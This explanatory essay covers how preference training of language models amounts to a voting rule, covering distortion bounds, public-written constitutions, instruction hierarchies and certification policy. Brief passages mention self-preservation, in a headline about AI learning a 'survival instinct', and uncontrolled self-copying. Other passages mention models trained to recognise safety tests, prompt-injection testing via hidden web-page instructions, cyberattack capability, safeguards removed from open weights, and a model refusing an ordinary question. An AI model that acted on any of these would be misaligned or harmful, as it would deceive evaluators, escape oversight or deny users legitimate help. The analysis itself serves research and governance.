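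But Derek Parfit pointed out that a policy that ruins the world over a century will also change who meets whom and who has children. The people born into the ruined world would not otherwise have existed, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say how the policy wronged them. John Rawls suggested choosing principles without knowing which generation you belong to, so that later generations' interests count even though nobody can identify their members. People can discuss such principles more easily than a machine can calculate them, because nobody has defined reasonable rejection precisely enough to use in a proof, and someone alive today would have to judge what the unborn could reject.

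## How preference training of language models combines people's judgments

Developers already combine many people's judgments when they train a chat assistant by RLHF. They pool comparisons from many raters, fit one reward model to them, and give every user the resulting assistant. These assistants are widely used, so RLHF provides evidence on how combining preferences works in practice.

The usual method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. When raters want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to holding a vote, so developers have chosen a voting rule whether or not they meant to.

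### The voting rule inside a reward model

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y a reward r(y), and predicts that a rater will prefer y to another answer z with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Developers look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

At the best fit, the share of comparisons that each answer is predicted to win equals the share it actually wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the rewards rank the answers by how often they win. The Borda count, a voting rule, ranks options the same way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated this old result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* and showed that pooling raters this way can lead to very different results from adding up their utilities.

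Suppose five people compare answers A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so a majority puts A first. In a Borda count, an answer gets a point each time someone ranks it above another answer, which gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model then predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, when B does so only 40% of the time. It also predicts that B will beat C 82% of the time, when B always does, and the two errors cancel out.

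B may still be the better choice, because it is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two people. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland answers. How developers prepare the data can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. Answers then rank by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. With the same votes, A now comes first, because it wins two contests and B wins one.

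The next stage of training can turn a narrow win into a near monopoly. In the standard theory, the trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(k r(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave y, and k sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If k is 10 and the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A. Three of the five people then hardly ever see the answer they like best.

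### Paraphrases that change the result

The Borda count also depends on which answers are compared. Suppose five people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 10 points to 9. If a paraphrase of C is added, and everyone ranks it next to C, B beats A by 16 points to 15, although C is nobody's first choice and nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. This matters for language models because they often write many versions of the same answer.

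Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. If C and its paraphrase shared the weight of one answer, A would win again. But developers have to decide how to measure closeness, since two pieces of medical advice with opposite meanings may differ only by the word "not".

### When one reward can't fit the raters

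In these examples, each answer had its own reward, which could take any value. Real reward models have to score answers that were not in their training data, so they calculate rewards from features that many answers share. Luise Ge and others proved in 2024 that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

To see how, suppose a reward model gives one weight to an answer's length and another to the number of mistakes it avoids. All the raters prefer fewer mistakes when two answers are equally long, but they care more about length. Short answers appeal to 60% of them and long answers to 40%. The training data contain these comparisons:

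- In 1,000 comparisons, one answer is a paragraph longer and has one mistake fewer. It wins 40% of the time.
- In another 1,000, one answer is three paragraphs shorter and has one mistake fewer. It wins 60% of the time.
- In 100, the answers are equally long and one has one mistake fewer. It always wins.

The best-fitting weights are about −0.18 for each extra paragraph and −0.07 for each mistake avoided. So if two answers are equally long, the reward model gives the higher score to the one with more mistakes. This happens because raters who like short answers choose the shorter one whether it is shorter by one paragraph or by three, but the reward model has to count a three-paragraph difference three times as much as a one-paragraph difference.

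The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy later showed the problem also occurs with more flexible reward models, but found that reweighting the comparisons can prevent it.

Majority cycles cause a different problem. When Ann, Ben and Cara ranked paperclips, staples and tape, each item beat another by two votes to one. A reward model predicts a two-to-one win only if the winner's reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Three such gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle have to add up to zero. The best fit gives all three items the same reward, so the model predicts a tie for every pair.

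Dong and colleagues find that adding features to the reward model can make this worse. If the model has too few features to distinguish two of the items, the cycle doesn't arise, but the model misses some real preferences. Adding features captures more preferences but also produces more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, including one about sushi, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

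Dong and colleagues also cite a result by Liu and others that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. This can't be true of every population. With three answers and every ranking equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three raters and rises only to about 8.8% as more are added. If a clear majority prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, adding raters makes a cycle less likely. But a language model can give a huge number of answers, and each extra one creates more chances for a cycle.

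### How much welfare is lost

A flawed voting rule may still serve people fairly well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) using distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method delivers. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more closely people's choices follow their preferences. If β is 10, a user choosing between two answers picks the one they value more 73% of the time when the difference in value is 0.1, and 99% of the time when it is 0.5.

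As with a single rater, mistakes can reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose that, in the five-person example, A is worth 0.1 more than B to each of three people, and B is worth 1 more than A to each of the other two. If nobody made mistakes, A would win 60% of comparisons with B. With β at 10, A wins only 44%, so B wins most of them, and B also has the higher total value.

But some differences in welfare don't show up in the votes. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. One of them is worth 1 to a tenth of users and nothing to the rest. Each of the other 99 is worth nothing to that tenth and about 0.022 to everyone else. With β at 10, every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so no method that uses one comparison per user can identify the exceptional answer. Choosing at random gives users 0.021 on average, and the exceptional answer would give them 0.1, so the distortion is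 about 4.8. Gölz and colleagues prove that for large β every such method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2.

They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a single reward. Nash learning looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any rival model. Developers usually also limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, and this limit makes a large difference to RLHF:

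| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The case with no bound arises when developers don't draw the two answers in each comparison independently.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original model tends to give. If some kind of answer makes up 20% of the model's output but only 1% of the comparisons, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3. Oko and colleagues assume that this logarithm never exceeds some number B, and they clip the rewards to keep them from becoming extreme. In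 a representative case, the distortion is then of order βB, apart from logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it is within a constant multiple of the best possible.

The two papers don't contradict each other, because Gölz and colleagues allow a mismatch of any size. RLHF therefore looks reasonable for a company whose raters compare new answers from the model it is about to train, but the guarantee is weaker if the company reuses comparisons of an older model's answers.

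Both papers rely on β being the same for everyone, but some raters are more careful than others. If one group of raters hurries and makes more mistakes, its preferences will look weaker than they are.

The bounds also get much worse if people never make mistakes. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) assumes that people report their rankings truthfully and that an answer's value to each person depends on how well its d features match what that person cares about. A rule that chooses randomly among the answers, with well-chosen probabilities, can achieve a distortion of order √d, while a rule that always picks a single winner can't do better than order d². With 100 features and constant factors of one, these bounds are 10 and 10,000.

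A distortion of 1 would mean that average welfare was as high as possible. Some people could still be worse off than they would be without the assistant, so even then it wouldn't be provably beneficial to each user.

### Guarantees for several groups at once

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the bound for Nash learning to several groups at once. If nobody belonged to more than one group, developers could train a separate model for each group. But a user may be a teacher, a parent and a beginner at programming, and can get only one answer to a question. With 20 overlapping groups, developers could have about a million combinations to train for.

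The new algorithm, GLHF, keeps a separate set of probabilities over the answers for each group. For each user, it combines the probabilities of all the groups the user belongs to, then updates them after the user makes one comparison. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most about β/2 for large β, measured against the best fixed probabilities for that group as a whole. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer, and the limit on training allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

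Guaranteeing a good result for every group takes little extra data as the number of groups grows, but much more if some groups are small. Suppose a million people, divided into ten groups, each make one comparison between answers to a single question with four possible answers. For a group that contains 5% of them, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that no fixed set of probabilities over the four answers would beat the trained model by more than about 61% to 39%. This is a worst-case bound, but it covers only one question, and real assistants answer many different ones.

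Brodkey and colleagues also tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, which means it got about 93% of the welfare that the best fixed probabilities would have given it. With Nash learning, the distortion was 1.28, or about 78% of that welfare. Developers who use the method have to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

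### Raters who lie

These guarantees assume that raters don't lie to influence the result. In the five-person example, the people who like A best can make A win by lying about B. If two of the three claim to prefer C to B, A has 6 points, B has 5 and C has 4. A paid rater may have little reason to lie, but a political campaign could organise thousands of users to rate an assistant's answers this way.

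One defence is Median-of-MLEs, an approximately strategy-proof training method by Kleine Buening and others. Taking a median limits the effect of exaggeration, as in the thermostat example, but it also limits the effect of sincere strong feelings. Suppose two raters give a weight of 0.1 to the length of an answer and a third gives it −2. The median, 0.1, favours longer answers, even though the average, −0.6, favours shorter ones, which would give the three raters more welfare in total.

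*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that are exactly strategy-proof when each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. One method holds a separate vote to choose between each pair of answers. Raters can't gain by exaggerating, because the vote records only which answer they prefer. But for the same reason, three people with a slight preference can outvote two with a strong one.

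Another method is random dictatorship, the rule the robot used when it picked one colleague at random and made whatever she named. This method can leave raters much worse off because it passes over compromises. Suppose each of 100 raters has a favourite answer worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. Random dictatorship gives each rater 0.01 on average, one ninetieth of what the compromise would give.

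Wojtowicz and colleagues find that RLHF can have the same average effect as random dictatorship if raters never make mistakes. The trained model must also choose between two answers with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry fit predicts. Each rater then influences its choices in proportion to the number of comparisons they made, and nobody gains by lying. But if developers train the model to give the answer with the highest reward, as in the five-person example, raters can again gain by lying.

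### What each alternative gives up

Different methods can give different answers for the same five people. The table below shows the average value they get in two cases with the same rankings, assuming they are honest and make no mistakes. In the first case, B is a good compromise because the three people who prefer A value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value A at 0 and B at 1. In the second case, B is a poor compromise because the three value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the other two value A at 0.9 and B at 1.

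| Method | Answer | Average value, B a good compromise | Average value, B a poor compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | B | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Nash learning | A | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Maximin | B in the first case, A in the second | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Random dictatorship | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Personalisation | Each person's favourite | 1 | 1 |

RLHF and Nash learning each do badly in one case, because rankings don't show whether B is a good compromise. Nash learning chooses A in both cases because a majority prefers A to each alternative, but in the first case two of the five people get nothing from A.

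When majority preferences form a cycle, Nash learning produces a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among the answers that no other set can beat on average. For Ann, Ben and Cara's preferences, it would choose each item a third of the time. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates still can.

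Maximin chooses the answer that is best for whoever is worst off. It does well in both cases, but only because developers are assumed in the table to know what each answer is worth to each person. A single comparison from each rater doesn't provide this information, since an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the raters feel strongly each way. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences. Even with full information, maximin can give up a large benefit to many people for a tiny benefit to one. If one answer is worth 1 to 99 people and 0.49 to one other person, and another is worth 0.5 to all 100, maximin chooses the second.

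Personalisation scores highest because nobody has to compromise. Most methods estimate a few numbers for each user from a handful of comparisons and use them to adjust a shared reward model. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers can narrow the range of information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't resolve conflicts over a single decision that affects several people, such as which of two patients gets a kidney they both need.

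## Who decides whose preferences count, and who enforces it

With two colleagues who want paperclips and one who wants staples, the office robot gets the highest total reward, 180, by making 90 paperclips. But if two cleaners who want only staples also use the cupboard, and the robot counts them too, the best choice becomes 90 staples, which score 270, compared with 250 for the mixed batch and still 180 for 90 paperclips. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Arrow's settles whether the robot should count the cleaners.

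### Choices that come before the vote

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the choices developers face in deciding whose preferences count. Ideally, everyone a system affects would have a say. Since that is rarely practical, developers could draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let each person pass their vote to someone they trust. Somebody would have to speak for small children and animals. In practice, developers have recruited raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

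Elections normally count every ballot equally, but a developer might give more weight to experienced raters, or less to raters who influence one another. Developers might also correct feedback for known biases. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether someone could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient opinions.

People could vote on single answers or on general principles. They could also split into groups, each with its own AI system, so that a minority doesn't have to live with the majority's choice. But the systems may come into conflict, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

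Even when all this is settled, the voting rule can decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Anyone who knew the rankings could choose the winner by choosing the voting rule. A Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant run-off voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A's over B, and B wins.

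People also need a way to object afterwards. A citizen who loses a vote can try to win the next one or sometimes go to court. A user who dislikes an assistant's rules can complain to the company or switch to a competitor.

### What happened when developers asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write rules for a language model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares answers against a list of written principles, called a constitution, and its judgments replace many of those made by human raters. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

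The participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own statements after voting on 30. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered out of scope. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. This left 275 statements.

To choose among the rest, they used voting patterns to divide the participants into two groups, and gave each statement s the score

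GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, a threshold that gave the public constitution 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. Suppose 65% of people are in the first group. A statement that 95% of the first group and 75% of the second accept has 88% support overall, but it scores 0.71 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group accept scores 0.74 and passes.

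Caputo objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller of the two groups, because a statement can pass only if at least 72.3% of each group accept it. But it doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own group. If 5% of each group reject a statement, it still scores 0.90.

About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

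The public's model was also two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. So a model can follow the rules people want for it without reflecting their opinions, which supports the argument that an assistant should follow norms for its role.

Nobody directly measured whether the model followed its new constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The model trained on the public's constitution was an experiment, and the process didn't oblige Anthropic to adopt the public's rules for Claude.

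In 2023, OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the company's own trial, which compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

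That figure somewhat overstates how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI admits that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see from single conversations, such as mass political persuasion. That is a sensible reason for review, but the review left the final decision with OpenAI, which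 didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely public input is to change it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in such methods.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project that tested AI as a mediator between people who disagree. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a social or political issue. The system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement for the whole group, the members criticise it, and the system revises it. The researchers trained it to write statements that would get the highest approval from the group. Overall, the study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators,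 and groups were less divided afterwards.

The participants weren't writing rules for an AI system, and the statements weren't binding. A group may also approve a statement because it leaves out what they disagree about. All five users of the cupboard could endorse "the robot should make supplies that people need" without settling whether it should make paperclips or staples. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* finds relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

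### Whose instructions come first

Developers have meanwhile written down whose instructions their models should follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises the order in the version of February 2025:

1. OpenAI's own platform rules
2. the business that has built a product on the model
3. the user
4. default guidelines, which any of the others can change
5. text from elsewhere, such as a web page the model is reading

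Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has a similar order. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the business, which Anthropic calls the operator, then the user. But the order isn't strict, and operators can't turn Claude against users' basic interests.

Suppose a shop runs an assistant on its website and tells it to recommend only televisions that the shop sells. A customer asks for the best television for £500, and a rival shop has a better one. The assistant should follow the shop's instruction, within limits such as a rule against lying. A machine that gave everyone's preferences equal weight would probably tell the customer about the better one.

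An order of authority isn't a ranking of whose welfare matters. A hospital can give its doctors more say than its patients and still exist for the patients' benefit. A developer can also test for such an order fairly easily, for instance by hiding an instruction in a web page and checking that the model ignores it. Testing whether a machine had weighed billions of people's preferences correctly would be much harder.

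But the order leaves out people who never talk to the model, so they have to rely on the platform rules for protection. Russell told ERR Novaator that a machine should act in the interests of all humanity, not just one user. The company that writes the platform rules also has its own interests. The copy of the Model Spec in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. It also acknowledges that the models don't yet fully follow it.

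### Why companies don't wait for a proof

AI companies earn money when users like their products, and no authority requires them to prove that those products are beneficial. A company that spent a year on a proof could lose its customers to a competitor that didn't.

*Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, by Gilman, describes a conversation in which Russell discussed why companies keep racing when several of their leaders fear a catastrophe. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather they all stopped than all raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said that they would stop if everyone else agreed to. Russell also said that another chief executive, whom he didn't name, expects governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considers that the best case.

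Companies can't easily escape the dilemma through a private agreement, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits against AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A government could instead impose the same rule on all the companies.

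### Certification before release

Russell wants governments to require certification. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry should pace its progress, Russell replied that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. InternetUA reports that he drew a comparison with new aircraft, which can enter service only after they have passed their tests and the government has certified them, even if that takes more than a year. He told NDTV that AI needs "a barrier across the track", which a company may pass only by demonstrating that its system is safe. He thinks a careful reading of Amodei's essay also supports this requirement.

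Amodei had already called for something similar in June. He proposed mandatory tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and letting the government block or delay unsafe ones, Goel reports in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*. In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and passing could later become a condition of entering the US market, Marcus explains in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

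Certifiers would need a list of requirements. Russell told Sinha, in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, that it is very difficult to say exactly what is safe, but some behaviour is obviously unacceptable. An AI system must not copy itself without control, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. These requirements don't depend on agreement about how to weigh people's preferences. But he thinks they are very difficult to meet in practice, because nobody understands how these systems work.

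Russell also asked what chance of human extinction people would tolerate, and mentioned one in a million. A certifier relying on testing alone would need about three million realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million attempts.

A reader of Marcus's article also points out that if certifiers publish their tests in advance, companies can train models to recognise them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests. The reader adds that if the tests are secret, a company that fails can't easily tell whether the decision was fair. Osborne and Barez (2026) argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better ways to measure AI safety are urgently needed.

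Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the US administration prefer voluntary measures. The vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Zuckerberg wrote that internal controls and several layers of audits should give people more confidence that each company's technology "will work as intended". The best argument for this approach is that companies know their own models better than any regulator and can change their tests as fast as the models change. Some opponents of regulation also argue that regulating would let China win the AI race.

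Russell answers the argument about China by saying that losing control of an AI system would endanger every country, including the one that built it. He compares this with the international ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. But that ban was easier to enforce than a ban on unsafe AI would be, because CFCs are known chemicals and manufacturers had substitutes for them. Inspectors can't test a data centre for an unsafe AI system the way they can test for a chemical.

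### What the existing checks can verify

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump calls it morally binding. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".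 They could therefore approve a monitor that works as designed but looks for the wrong things.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Libnanews' *AI* describes Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to test them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents promptly, and protect the models from theft and tampering. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they comply. Providers do much of the testing themselves, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model and fine a provider that breaks the rules.

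Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The US Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

| Measure | Binding? | What it could verify | What it could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | That a provider tested for serious risks and acted on what it found | That the tests found every serious risk |
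| Illinois audits | Yes | That a company met the standard its auditor applied | That the standard was high enough |
| White House accord | No | That a company's controls work as the company intended | That they are the right controls |

These checks don't test whether a model is beneficial in Russell's sense. To test that, an auditor would first have to decide whose preferences to count and how to weigh them. A company could meet every requirement in the table with a safety case, without proving a theorem.

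The US government has also intervened directly. Gilman reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release, because tests had shown an alarming ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. It could act quickly without a certification law, but did so only after the model was in use.

A certificate for a company's release also doesn't cover what other people do with the model afterwards. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download a copy and train the safeguards out of it. The certificate for the original then no longer means much. Russell told ERR Novaator that nobody can stop such copies from spreading, so the only solution is to build a lock into the chips that run them. Chip makers would have to include the lock in all their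 products, but a country that made its own chips could leave it out. This is one reason he wants the United States, China and other countries to agree on minimum standards.
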